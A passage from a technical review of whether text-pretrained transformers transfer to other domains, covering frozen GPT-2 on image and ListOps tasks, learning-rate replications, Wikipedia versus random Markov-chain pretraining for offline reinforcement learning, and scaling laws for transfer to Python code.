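The few trainable weights in the frozen model contribute far more to its accuracy than text pretraining does. On CIFAR-10, a text-trained body with only a trainable output layer scored 25%. Training the normalisation scales and shifts as well raised this to 54%, adding the input layer raised it to 60%, and adding the positional embeddings raised it to 68%. A randomly initialised body went from 20% to 46%, 56% and 62% through the same stages. The text-trained body scored four to eight points higher at each stage, while the trainable 0.1% of weights added more than 40 points to either body.

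Pretraining a transformer on text does not guarantee that it will work well when frozen. Lu and colleagues repeated ListOps with three other text-trained transformers. BERT matched GPT-2, but T5 and Longformer scored 15.4% and 17.0%, about half of what GPT-2's architecture achieved with random weights. Architecture therefore matters at least as much on this task as what the model learned from text. On CIFAR-10, going from 12 to 36 layers improved both text-trained and randomly initialized models, but the gap between them stayed at about six points.

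### How much the spread of the weights explains

The statistics-only start keeps the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights in each layer and nothing else. Let $R$, $S$ and $T$ be the accuracies with default random weights, statistics-only weights and text-trained weights. The share of the pretraining gain that the statistics recover is

$$\frac{S-R}{T-R}.$$

On ListOps this share is $(37.4-34.3)/(38.4-34.3)$, or about 76% (3.1 points out of 4.1). It is 87% on MNIST (5.5 points out of 6.3), 50% on proteins (1.7 out of 3.4) and 100% on bit memory. It is negative on both CIFAR-10 tasks because the statistics-only body scored lower than the default random one, by 5.2 points on patches and 3.0 on single pixels.

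The percentages are imprecise because each accuracy comes from a single run and the gains in the denominator are small. If the statistics-only body had scored one point lower on ListOps, the share would have been 51%.

The control weakens the shared-structure explanation most on bit memory. Random weights with the right spread retrieved the hidden string perfectly, so the text-trained body's success didn't depend on anything specific that its heads had learned from text. This is probably because a wider spread sharpens attention. A query and a key are each the product of a vector and a random matrix, so their dot product grows with the square of the spread. At GPT-2's default spread of 0.02, the scaled scores within a head have a standard deviation of about 0.3. A position one standard deviation above the average then gets only $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.4, times the weight of an average position,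 and the head roughly averages over all 120 tokens. If the spread were 0.06, the scores would be nine times as large and that position would get about 16 times the weight. A random head can then single out individual tokens, and the trainable input layer can learn to use this. This calculation applies to random matrices at the start of training and doesn't measure the networks in the experiment, but it shows how scale alone could turn a failure into a perfect score.

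It would also help explain why the normalisation scales matter so much. They multiply the vectors before the queries and keys are computed, so training them can sharpen attention that the frozen weights leave diffuse. With random weights, XOR accuracy was 50% when only the output layer was trained and 100% when the normalisation scales and shifts were trained too.

These results therefore partly support the easier-start explanation. A good scale accounts for much of the gain on three or four of the tasks. It can't be the cause on photographs, because GPT-2's spread by itself made results worse, while its actual weights helped. Something else about those weights must have offset the harm and then added 6.5 points on patches.

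That something need not be a learned computation. Luo and Shen found thousands of extreme values in some layers of the larger, 24-layer GPT-2, but no significant outliers in the same architecture trained on images. Random weights drawn from a bell curve can match GPT-2's mean and spread and still have almost none of these outliers. The control also can't show how easily the body would train, because the body is never trained. Li and colleagues' work on protein models has the same limit.

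### The learning rate changes the conclusion

When Lu and colleagues also unfroze the whole text-trained network, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.6% to 21.0% on its pixel-by-pixel version. The learning rate may explain the drop, so these results don't establish that training on images destroyed useful computations learned from text. They kept the rate at 0.001, as in every task except proteins, and acknowledged that this was not ideal for training so many more weights.

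Later in 2021, Rothermel and colleagues tested learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 on four of the tasks. They used a 12-layer GPT-2 throughout and ran every condition with three random seeds. They picked the best rate and stopping point using a separate validation set, which the original code didn't have. They left out the bit tasks, which the original networks had already solved, and proteins, which the released code didn't support.

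They also repaired ListOps. The original code cut every expression off at 512 tokens, although some ran to 2,000, and it dropped the closing brackets. As a result, "MAX 1 MIN 2 3 9" could mean MAX(1, MIN(2, 3, 9)), which is 2, or MAX(1, MIN(2, 3), 9), which is 9. The first set of ListOps scores, including the 76% share above, is therefore weak evidence of whether a language model can parse nested structure. The table below gives mean test accuracy, in percent, on the repaired task.

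| Body | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10, patches | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, frozen | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Text-trained, frozen | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Random, fully trained | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Text-trained, fully trained | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing did worse than full training on every task, by more than ten points on CIFAR-10 and ListOps. This refuted the claim that freezing does not hurt performance. The finding that unfreezing does harm was also wrong, because the fully trained text network rose from 32.9% to 77.7% on CIFAR-10 once it had a suitable learning rate.

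The more modest claim, that frozen text-trained weights beat frozen random ones, held on all four tasks, but tuning the learning rate changed the sizes of the gaps a great deal. On MNIST the gap shrank from 6.3 points to 0.5, because a random body with a good learning rate reached 98.0%. That is higher than the statistics-only start had reached at the untuned rate, so most of the MNIST gain that the weight statistics seemed to explain was a gain over a badly tuned baseline. On single pixels the gap grew from 2.5 points to 10.5, so an untuned comparison can understate transfer as well as overstate it.

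With full training, starting from text-trained rather than random weights clearly helps on only one task, the single-pixel one, where it added 5.8 points. It added 0.3 points on MNIST and made no difference on patch-based CIFAR-10. On ListOps the text-trained network did slightly worse, though the gap was within the noise. So text training can give a network something that random weights lack, as the frozen comparison on ListOps suggests, without any lasting benefit, because full training supplies it anyway.

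The single-pixel result also deserves some caution. After 300,000 training steps, the text-trained network classified 91% of its training images correctly and the random-start network only 74%. The random-start network was still far from fitting its data, so longer training might have reduced the 5.8-point gap. However, Rothermel and colleagues found the same gap with DistilGPT2, a six-layer network trained to imitate GPT-2, which makes a fluke less likely.

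Rothermel and colleagues left open which qualities of a task make pretraining useful. Pretraining may help with single pixels and not patches because a patch already groups neighbouring pixels, while a network that reads pixels one at a time has to learn that the pixel directly above is 32 tokens back. Attention heads trained on text may be better at relating tokens across such distances. That would be a limited kind of shared structure, but a better-conditioned starting point for training on long sequences would produce the same scores.

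Text pretraining improved training speed on more tasks than it improved final accuracy. Rothermel and colleagues counted the steps that each network with all its weights trained needed to match the best score of the frozen text-trained network. On single pixels, this took 53,000 steps from text-trained weights and 180,000 from random ones. On patches, it took 43,000 and 70,000 steps, although both networks reached the same final accuracy. Text-trained weights were slower on ListOps, needing 190,000 steps compared with 100,000 from random weights. On the image tasks, the frozen network was slower than both, taking 240,000 to 380,000 steps.

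In the 2022 conference version of the original paper, Lu and colleagues reported the same accuracies and again claimed that frozen networks were comparable to fully trained ones. They stated that each accuracy came from one seed, and they did not cite the learning-rate study. Researchers continued to use the frozen design long afterward, including in forecasting, where they froze most of a language model in much the same way.

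### Later tests on images

These were early results with a small language model. Later experiments used larger models and more kinds of data, but not always better baselines.

Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Pre-trained Language Models on Cross-Domain Datasets*, fine-tuned T5, BART, BERT and GPT-2 on ListOps, single-pixel CIFAR-10 and proteins. They kept the pretrained word embeddings instead of starting with a new input layer, so a grey level of 87 entered the network as the number 87 would in a sentence. They report large gains over transformers trained from scratch. T5 reached 64.2% on ListOps against 37.3%, and 58.5% on single-pixel CIFAR-10 against 44.2%.

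The scores for training from scratch came from an earlier benchmark paper that tested different architectures. The tuned random-start GPT-2 of Rothermel and colleagues is a much stronger baseline. It scored 62.0% on single pixels, about level with BART, the best of the four text-trained models, at 62.1%. On ListOps it scored 57.6%, while the text-trained GPT-2 of Ballout and colleagues scored 43.2% on shorter expressions. T5 remains ahead on ListOps, but without a random-start T5 we can't tell how much of its lead comes from text and how much from its architecture, which can attend to tokens on both sides. Overlap between the task and the pretraining text is also a more plausible explanation here than usual. When digits and operators keep their word embeddings, a network trained on a lot of text about numbers may already represent 7 as larger than 3.

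Ballout and colleagues also concluded that pretrained embeddings are necessary, because GPT-2 scored 62.0% on single pixels with them, while Lu and colleagues had reported 21.0% for a fully trained GPT-2 with a new input layer. But the 21.0% resulted from the high learning rate. With a better rate, a model with a new input layer reached 67.8%.

Luo and Shen's 2026 image experiments did train random-start networks of the same architecture. Besides the CIFAR-10 results described earlier, they found gains on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. GPT-2 scored 60.4% with pretrained weights against 58.0% from a random start, and Llama 3.2-1B scored 64.7% against 49.3%. Copying GPT-2's layers into an object detector also raised its precision score from 36.2 to 38.3. But they used one learning rate, 0.001, for both starts, so the random-start classifiers may not have had their best setting. They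 did vary the learning rate in a separate experiment, but it tested an intermediate training stage with random labels, which helped at every rate they tried. The gains for GPT-2 are only about two points, so tuning could matter. Tuning probably wouldn't erase all of Llama's 15-point gain, but that gain is measured against a weak baseline, as in the CIFAR-10 result.

Luo and Shen's comparison with time-series pretraining also weakens the case for text in particular. They replaced the text-trained weights with those of Chronos-T5, a model trained to forecast time series. The time-series weights gave higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (88.2% against 87.1%) and on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet (79.7% against 76.2%), but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 (58.1% against 60.4%). Luo and Shen conclude that text is the better source, and the text-trained weights did give higher accuracy on the training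 images. The two models also have different architectures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pretraining data, but it doesn't suggest that classifying images requires something a model can learn only from text.

They also measured the curvature of the loss around the two starting points. Total curvature was about 15 times higher around the text-trained weights, and it was concentrated in a few directions. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that pretraining makes the loss surface smoother, which would mean less curvature. They suggest that the text-trained network starts near a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in many directions, and that training can leave it easily. That might still make for an easier start.

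Text-trained weights sometimes give an image network no advantage. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) trained a single transformer to caption pictures, then tested how useful its frozen image features were for other tasks. Starting from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, gave no stronger features than starting from scratch. The suggested reason is that a network that already predicts text well can lower its captioning loss by relying on the preceding words. In a related test, networks that started from Qwen weights directed much of their attention to the prompt and little to the picture. However, when Luo and Shen used GPT-2 as the image encoder in a system with a separate language model, text-trained weights beat random ones on all the question-answering tests they report. Whether language skill helps with images may depend on whether the training objective lets the network rely on that skill instead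 of the picture.

### Later tests on proteins and DNA

There is less evidence from biological sequences, and it is harder to interpret. The tuned replication did not cover the protein result of Lu and colleagues. Ballout and colleagues reached a similar 12.9% with a fully trained GPT-2 and 13.9% with a small T5, but they again took their scratch-trained comparison, 9.0%, from the literature. A fully trained LSTM had scored 12% on the same task, so the text-trained networks beat a fair baseline by one or two percentage points at most.

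A test in the opposite direction, from proteins to language, gives some reason to think that the kind of pretraining data matters. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (2021) used SCAN, a task in which the network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. A T5 pretrained on protein sequences did about 11 points worse than the same network trained from scratch, while pretraining on text raised accuracy from about 43% to about 65%. If pretraining helped only by adding more data or making the weights easier to train in general, protein pretraining should have helped too. The result is weaker evidence about transfer from text to proteins, since a computation can be useful in one direction but not the other.

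*Find Central Dogma Again* (2025) tested whether GPT-2 could classify pairs of DNA and protein sequences without fine-tuning. With text pretraining alone, it performed about as well as guessing. A version pretrained on DNA and proteins scored 0.63 and 0.58 on two test sets, and adding English to its pretraining raised these scores to 0.67 and 0.69. The paper presents this as a hint that natural language contains some of the patterns of genetic sequences. But adding English also means more training, so separating the two effects would require a comparison with a model given an equal amount of extra DNA or unrelated data.

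Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) adapted text-trained language models to genomics in *L2G*. One task was to predict the activity of enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes. The adapted model identified important motifs, the short patterns to which regulatory proteins bind. This shows that a text-trained model can become a useful genomics model, but it could have learned to find motifs from the DNA during adaptation rather than from text.

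A more recent result that resembles transfer from text to DNA probably has a different cause. *Inter-Model Semantic Hub* (2026) passed the output of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, into four frozen language models through a connection that required no training. Real DNA raised the language models' accuracy on multiple sets of questions by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with shuffled DNA. With a connection built from mismatched genes, accuracy stayed within about a point of its level with a sham input. The language models seem to have gained mainly by recognising known genes they had read about during pretraining, which is overlap between the text and the target. Evo 2, rather than the language models, had learned to process DNA sequences.

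## Wikipedia and random Markov chains as preparation for robot control

Learning by trial and error is slow and can damage a robot. In offline reinforcement learning, the network instead learns only from a fixed set of recordings made by another controller. Each recording lists, for every moment, the robot's state (such as its joint angles), its action (how hard each motor pushes) and its reward (for a walking robot, largely how fast it moves forward). If the other controller was mediocre, a network that simply copies it will be mediocre too.

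The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns this into sequence prediction. It replaces each reward with the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end. Rewards of 2, 3 and 1 become returns of 6, 4 and 1. For each moment, the network reads the return-to-go, then the state, then the action. It learns to predict each action from everything before it, so it learns which actions go with high or low returns. In the procedure described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the operator gives the trained network a desired return and the current state, and the network outputs an action. The operator then lowers the desired return by the reward the robot received and repeats the process. For a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, experimenters often ask for a return of 3,600, more than an expert controller's 3,234.

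The main benchmark, D4RL, scores controllers on a scale where random actions get 0 and an expert gets 100. It has several sets of recordings for each robot. The "medium" set comes from a partly trained controller, "medium-replay" from that controller's whole training history, and "medium-expert" from both that controller and an expert.

### What Wikipedia pretraining added

Reid and colleagues used a transformer the same size as the standard Decision Transformer, with three layers, one attention head per layer and 128 numbers per position. They first trained it on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They also fine-tuned three larger pretrained networks: GPT-2, the text half of CLIP (trained to match captions with pictures) and ImageGPT (trained to predict the next pixel in a picture). The table gives average scores over nine sets of recordings.

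| Starting weights | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 74.7 |
| Small network trained on Wikipedia | 78.3 |
| GPT-2 | 80.1 |
| CLIP text encoder | 76.3 |
| ImageGPT | 3.7 |

The evidence for the 3.6-point gain from Wikipedia is weaker than it looks. Reid and colleagues took the score for a randomly initialized network from the original Decision Transformer paper instead of running that network themselves. They used three random seeds and stopped training early. Hopper's medium dataset alone accounted for 44% of the total gain. They also added two training objectives, one that pulled the robot inputs towards word embeddings and one that continued training the network on text. But removing either objective lowered the score by at most 1.2 points on any medium dataset.

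They describe training as three to six times faster. In their timings, the small Wikipedia network came within two points of its best score in 36 to 48 minutes, four to five times faster than the random-start network, which took about three hours. GPT-2 was more than twice as fast as the random-start network despite being 144 times larger. However, these are clock times, and the random-start network ran on different code. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a study from New York University (NYU), counted weight updates instead. The random-start network needed 14,100 updates on average to reach 90% of its final score, and the Wikipedia network needed 13,200 to reach that same score, a saving of only 6%. The two studies used different target scores, so they don't contradict each other, but much of the reported speed-up may have come from the code or the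 choice of target.

Reid and colleagues concluded that their results hint at "some underlying universal structure across sequence modeling domains". Their test with frozen weights gives little support to a strong version of this claim. Freezing the Wikipedia-trained body lowered the scores on the medium sets from 82.1 to 57.7 for Hopper, from 77.8 to 63.3 for the Walker robot and from 43.3 to 26.4 for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. All three frozen scores are below those of the random-start network. Whatever the body had learned from text, it wasn't enough to control a robot without further training.

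### Why image pretraining failed

The ImageGPT result is good evidence against the idea that the amount of pretraining data alone explains the benefit. GPT-2 and ImageGPT had each trained on about 10 billion tokens. If only the amount of training mattered, they should have helped about equally, but starting from GPT-2 scored 5.4 points higher than starting from random weights, and starting from ImageGPT scored 71 points lower.

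Reid and colleagues suggest that robot recordings resemble text because both are naturally sequential, whereas a picture becomes a sequence only when someone unrolls its pixels. But a lack of shared structure doesn't explain why ImageGPT scored so low. If it had merely learned nothing useful for robots, it should have scored about 75, as random weights do. Something about its weights must have interfered with training.

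Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, reproduced the failure and looked for its cause in the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. The training code clips gradients, scaling them all down when their overall size exceeds 0.25. ImageGPT's gradients were mostly at this limit, while those of GPT-2 and the random-start network stayed below it. Most of the size of ImageGPT's gradients came from a few parameters, the scale and shift of the first normalisation step. If these push the overall size to 10, clipping divides every gradient by 40, including the small ones for the rest of the network. Clipping also makes the gradients from large and small errors the same overall size, so the network gets less information about which errors matter.

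Takagi proposes clipping as only a partial cause. ImageGPT also had twice as many layers as GPT-2, so the two networks differed in more than their training data.

A later experiment with Atari games suggests that image-trained weights don't have to be harmful. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) froze ImageGPT's weights and trained small LoRA corrections to them. The resulting model averaged 113.6 over six sets of recordings, close to the 117.7 of a random-start Decision Transformer, and collapsed on only one. The games' inputs are pictures, which may have suited ImageGPT better than joint angles. Still, the result fits the idea that the original failure came more from how the network was fine-tuned than from what it had learned from images.

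### Learning without any context

Takagi also compared GPT-2's text-trained weights with random weights in the same architecture. The text-trained weights scored 79.5 on the Hopper robot's medium set, while the random weights scored 67.7. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on the HalfCheetah and Walker sets.

The text-trained network didn't seem to represent the robot data any better than the random-start network did. Takagi estimated how much information each network's internal vectors contained about the inputs and the correct actions, and found less in the text-trained network. Fine-tuning also changed the text-trained weights relatively little. Takagi inferred that the network was using something it had kept from pretraining, possibly its ability to handle context.

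To test this, Takagi removed the context by giving the networks only one moment of a recording instead of the usual last 20. The text-trained network still learned quickly, and faster than the random-start network. Its final score on Hopper was 83.7, compared with −0.2 for the random-start network. Their respective scores were 47.7 and 49.0 on HalfCheetah, and 69.0 and 69.1 on Walker.

Takagi then put one text-trained layer at a time into an otherwise random network. On Hopper, every layer except the second sped up learning. The layers that helped also largely kept the typical attention distance they had on text. From these results, Takagi proposed that language pretraining gives a network "context-like information", which it can use even when it is given no context.

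The proposal is hard to reconcile with the experiment. When the input covers only one moment, an induction circuit, for example, has no earlier occurrence to find, so it can't explain the faster learning. Weights that are easier to train could explain it, and also why almost any single text-trained layer helped. Transplanting layers of random weights with the same mean and spread as the text-trained ones would help distinguish these possibilities.

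The Hopper result also needs repeating. Takagi used only one random seed for the analysis, and the random-start network's score of −0.2 means it did no better than random actions. This may have been a failed run, since the same network did as well as the text-trained one on the other two robots.

### Replacing Wikipedia with a random Markov chain

The NYU researchers asked whether the first phase needs language at all. They replaced Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their chain has 100 states, each of which serves as a token. For each state, they draw 100 random numbers $u_1, \dots, u_{100}$ from a uniform distribution and set the probability of moving to state $j$ to

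$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} e^{u_k/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Each sequence starts with a random state, and each later state is drawn using the probabilities of the state before it. The network learns to predict the next state, just as a language model learns to predict the next token.

Such a chain is almost pure noise. If the random numbers lie between 0 and 1, the most likely next state is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the least likely one. A network that gives every state the same probability has a loss of $\ln 100$, or about 4.61, and perfect knowledge of the chain would lower this only to about 4.56.

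The researchers used the same small network as Reid and colleagues. They added a four-legged robot called Ant, for a total of 12 sets of recordings, and fine-tuned on each set for 100,000 updates with 20 random seeds. They measured a final score, which is the average of the last four evaluations, and a best score, which is the highest at any point during fine-tuning.

| First phase | Updates in first phase | Final score | Best score |
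|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.7 | 82.0 |
| Wikipedia | 80,000 | 69.9 | 82.8 |
| One-step chain | 1,000 | 70.5 | 83.6 |
| One-step chain | 20,000 | 73.6 | 84.7 |
| Two-step chain | 20,000 | 73.0 | 83.6 |
| Five-step chain | 20,000 | 71.8 | 83.1 |
| Independent random tokens | 20,000 | 71.3 | 82.5 |

The one-step chain raised the final score by 5.9 points and Wikipedia by 2.2. Even independent random tokens, which contain no pattern, raised it by 3.6. In the two-step and five-step chains, the next state depends on the previous two or five states, somewhat as a word depends on several earlier words. These longer dependencies didn't help. Reid and colleagues had similarly found that tripling the context length made no difference to the robot scores.

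Making the chain more predictable didn't help either. At a temperature of 0.01, a few next states have nearly all the probability, so the network has much more to learn, but it scored only 71.7 in the end. At a temperature of 100, where all next states are almost equally likely, it scored 71.9. Pretraining the network just to output the token it had received, which requires no prediction of the future, gave 70.0, about the same as Wikipedia.

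The first phase could also be very short. A network trained on the chain for 1,000 updates, or about 66 million tokens, did at least as well as one trained on more than 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The learning rate was still rising over the first 10,000 updates, so this short phase never used more than a tenth of the full rate. Extending the chain phase beyond 20,000 updates made little difference. These results fit the explanation that pretraining gives later training an easier start much better than the explanation that it helps by adding more data.

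Extra training on the robot recordings could account for the whole gain from Wikipedia, but not for the gain from the Markov chain. With 80,000 extra updates on the recordings, a network that started from random weights scored 70.7, slightly above the 69.9 of the Wikipedia network, which had received the same total number of updates. With 20,000 extra updates it scored only 69.1, well below the 73.6 of the network pretrained for 20,000 updates on the chain.

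#### A method without attention

Random data also helped Conservative Q-Learning, which uses small feedforward networks instead of a transformer and doesn't process sequences. It estimates the return that will follow each possible action and deliberately gives low estimates to actions missing from the recordings. The NYU researchers first trained the networks to predict the next state in a randomly generated world, where each state and action was a fixed vector of random numbers. About four minutes of this pretraining raised the average final score from 78.0 to 84.9. Pretraining on independently drawn states and actions gave 83.7. The same number of extra updates on the robot recordings gave no improvement.

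The researchers worked out that, when the data is independent, the network learns in this first phase to output almost the same vector whatever its input. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state, so the best prediction for a given state and action is the average of all the states that follow them in the data. With independent data, that average is nearly the same for every state and action. Robot control probably doesn't need this computation, but learning it could plausibly leave the weights in a better condition for training.

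This shows that a gain of several points on these benchmarks is possible without attention or anything learned from sequences, though transformers may benefit for a different reason.

### How reliable the differences are

The NYU study reports an average of 67.7 ± 5.4 for the random start and 69.9 ± 5.6 for Wikipedia. The ± figures are the typical spread between individual runs on one set of recordings, and an average over 12 sets and 20 seeds is much more precise. If the runs are independent, the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.6 points for the difference between two such averages. Wikipedia's 2.2-point gain over the random start is more than three times that, and the Markov chain's 3.7-point lead over Wikipedia is about six times. Random tokens lead Wikipedia by 1.4 points, only a little more than twice the standard error, so it is safer to call those two roughly equal.

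This calculation covers only the variation between fine-tuning runs. A different random chain, or a second run of the first phase, might give a somewhat different result. The temperature tests give a rough idea of how much, because a chain at a temperature of 100 is nearly identical to independent random tokens, yet their scores differed by 0.6.

The choice between final and best scores matters more. With best scores instead of final ones, the gain from Wikipedia shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.8, the gain from random tokens from 3.6 to 0.5, and the gain from the chain from 5.9 to 2.7. All the networks reached good scores at some point, but the one that started from random weights fell back further by the end. Pretraining therefore seems to have done more to steady the late stages of training than to raise the best score the network could reach.

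Final scores are the fairer measure for practical use, because finding the best moment to stop would require testing the controller on the robot, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. The highest of many noisy evaluations also overstates performance. But Reid and colleagues stopped early, so their results should be compared with the best scores. On the nine sets of recordings that both studies used, the best scores in the NYU study average 73.8 for the random start and 74.7 for Wikipedia pretraining. That gain of 0.9 points is a quarter of the 3.6 that Reid and colleagues reported.

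Text pretraining did better in another replication, at least on the walking and hopping robots. Shi and colleagues ran Reid and colleagues' method with a network the size of GPT-2 and three seeds. On the full medium sets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker, it scored 61.6 on average, compared with 57.9 for a random-start Decision Transformer. With 10% of the recordings or less, it scored 51.4 compared with 39.4. It did much worse than the random start on tasks with rare rewards, such as operating a simulated kitchen (23.8 against 36.5), and on three Atari games (78.2 against 182.6). The random-start network had 7 million weights and the pretrained one had 125 million, so neither the gains nor the losses can be attributed to pretraining alone.

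### Whether text helped for the same reason

Pretraining on random tokens helped as much as pretraining on Wikipedia, so a gain of that size doesn't require language or any pattern in the data. The NYU researchers also conclude that the Wikipedia gain doesn't come from special properties of language. The scores alone don't establish this, because different causes can have effects of the same size. Wikipedia might have taught the network a useful computation, while random tokens might have made its weights easier to train.

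The total gain makes this less likely. Training on Wikipedia also adjusts the weights, so it should provide much of the same easier start. If it also added a useful computation, Wikipedia should have beaten random tokens, but it scored slightly lower. The computation could have helped much only if Wikipedia provided a much worse start than random tokens did. The Wikipedia phase was longer and had a far larger vocabulary, but neither difference seems to do much harm, since the chain still gave 73.8 after 80,000 updates and 72.4 with 100,000 states. Any computation learned from text therefore probably helped robot control very little in this small network.

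Wikipedia and random tokens mostly help with the same recordings. Across the 12 sets, the correlation between their gains is about 0.7, and both helped most on Hopper's medium-expert set. This is weak evidence of a common cause, because both gains are measured from the same random-start scores, and an unlucky low score there raises both. Some sets also have more room for improvement by any method. For example, another 80,000 updates on the robot data raised the score on that Hopper set from 73.6 to 92.4.

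A better test would be to train on random tokens first and Wikipedia second. The Wikipedia phase should add little if both help only by making the weights easier to train. If text also teaches something useful, the gains should at least partly add up. Another good test would be to start from random weights with the same statistics as the Wikipedia-trained weights.

It is also unclear what makes the start easier. The NYU researchers suspect that pretraining makes optimization smoother, but the measurements so far don't clearly support this. Takagi found that gradients from different training examples conflicted more in GPT-2 than in the random-start network, which should make training harder. In the NYU study, fine-tuning changed the weights less after any kind of pretraining than from a random start. But among the pretrained networks, the one trained on Wikipedia changed least and scored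 lowest, while the one trained on Markov chains changed most and scored highest, so staying close to the pretrained weights wasn't an advantage in itself.

The results with random tokens also undermine Reid and colleagues' explanation for ImageGPT's failure. Independent random tokens have even less sequential structure than unrolled pixels, yet pretraining on them helped, so a lack of such structure can't be enough to make pretraining harmful.

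### Larger networks and later tests

A network with three attention heads in total can learn only a little from Wikipedia. A larger language model has far more computations that could transfer, so the NYU results don't settle what happens with GPT-2 or its successors. As Reid and colleagues increased the size of the network, scores from random starting weights tended to fall, probably because of overfitting, while scores with text pretraining tended to rise. This could mean that larger models transfer more from text, or that they depend more on good starting weights.

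Shi and colleagues tested GPT-2 against random weights more directly. Their method freezes GPT-2, trains LoRA corrections and uses more elaborate input layers. They compared it with the same method using frozen random weights in place of GPT-2's, and with a standard Decision Transformer.

| Tasks | Text-trained GPT-2 with LoRA | Random GPT-2 with LoRA | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and hopping robots | 58.8 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
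| Tasks with rare rewards | 36.7 | 31.6 | 23.3 |

Frozen random weights gave about two thirds of the improvement over the Decision Transformer, so most of it came from the method and the larger network. Text-trained weights added another five points, which is the best evidence here that a larger language model contributes something. But the random weights had GPT-2's default initial scale instead of its trained scale, so part of the five points could be an effect of scale. The gain was also uneven, since text-trained and random weights were practically equal on HalfCheetah with any amount of data.

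Shi and colleagues also pretrained GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia articles with the words in random order, to test whether the benefit came merely from training the network beforehand. This network was competitive with the Decision Transformer. On some tasks, though, both it and a network they had trained for a limited time on articles in their normal order did worse than the released GPT-2. The released GPT-2 was trained on far more text than either, so its advantage doesn't show that word order matters. Shuffled articles also keep their word frequencies, so they are less random than the independent tokens in the NYU study.

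The same question came up in *Decision Transformer with Task-Aware Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026). They trained a controller on many related tasks and tested it on new ones, with five random seeds. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, a controller built on the text-trained Llama 3.2-1B achieved an average return of 1,292. Replacing the text-trained weights with frozen random ones lowered this to 917. This appears to be a much larger benefit from text than Shi and colleagues found.

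However, a random-start Decision Transformer with only 0.6 million weights scored 1,218, and a text-trained GPT-2 scored 1,187. A small network with all its weights trainable thus did about as well as a much larger, mostly frozen language model. Each task also came with an English description. The small network received it through a separate text-trained encoder, while the random version of Llama had to process it with frozen random weights. Llama's low score in that version may therefore come more from failing to process the instructions than from failing to control the arm.

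## From English text to Python code: transfer measured as extra data

A five-point gain in robot control can't be compared directly with a five-point gain in image accuracy. Hernandez and colleagues avoided this problem by expressing the benefit of pretraining as an equivalent amount of extra target data. Their target was Python code from GitHub, which is much closer to English than joint angles are. Python has its own strict grammar, but programmers write comments and name functions in English.

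### Measuring transfer in characters of Python

They trained transformers on Python starting from random weights, from a network pretrained on 24 billion characters of English web pages, Wikipedia and books, or from a network pretrained on equal parts English text and code in other programming languages, mostly C, Java and JavaScript. They varied the network size and the amount of Python over four orders of magnitude each, and stopped each run where the loss on held-out Python was lowest.

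"Scaling Laws for Transfer" took networks pretrained on English text and fine-tuned each on $D_F$ characters of Python. The effective data transferred, $D_T$, is the extra Python, beyond $D_F$, that a network of the same size starting from random weights needed to reach the same loss. In one example, a network with 40 million weights was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and $D_T$ was about 1,000 times that amount.

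When Python was scarce, a simple formula described the results well:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, excluding the vocabulary and positional embeddings, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each kind of pretraining.

| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

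For a network with 100 million weights and one million characters of Python, text pretraining is worth

$$D_T = 19{,}000 \times (10^6)^{0.18} \times (10^8)^{0.38} \approx 19{,}000 \times 12 \times 1{,}100 \approx 2.5 \times 10^8$$

characters of Python, and the mixture is worth about $8.7 \times 10^8$. These amounts are in characters, not tokens. The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of Python. The multiplier is the total effective data, $D_F + D_T$, divided by $D_F$.

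| Python for fine-tuning | $D_T$ from text | Multiplier | $D_T$ from mixture | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 200 million | 670 | 770 million | 2,600 |
| 1 million | 250 million | 250 | 870 million | 870 |
| 10 million | 380 million | 39 | 1.1 billion | 110 |

The formula holds only while $D_F$ is at most a tenth of $D(N)$, the amount of Python that brings a network of size $N$ to within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Larger networks have a larger $D(N)$. Even for networks with only a million weights, pretraining began to hurt only above roughly 100 million characters, so the examples in the table should be within the range. The fit is approximate. For the 40-million-weight network, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, roughly half the value Hernandez and colleagues read from their curves.

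### What the constants reveal about distance

If the first phase had also used Python, a billion characters of pretraining would count as about a billion characters of Python data, regardless of how much more Python followed or how large the network was. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would then be zero. A low $\alpha$ therefore means that pretraining acts more like a fixed stock of target data, so Hernandez and colleagues use it to measure how close two domains are. They call the measure directed because English may be closer to Python than Python is to English.

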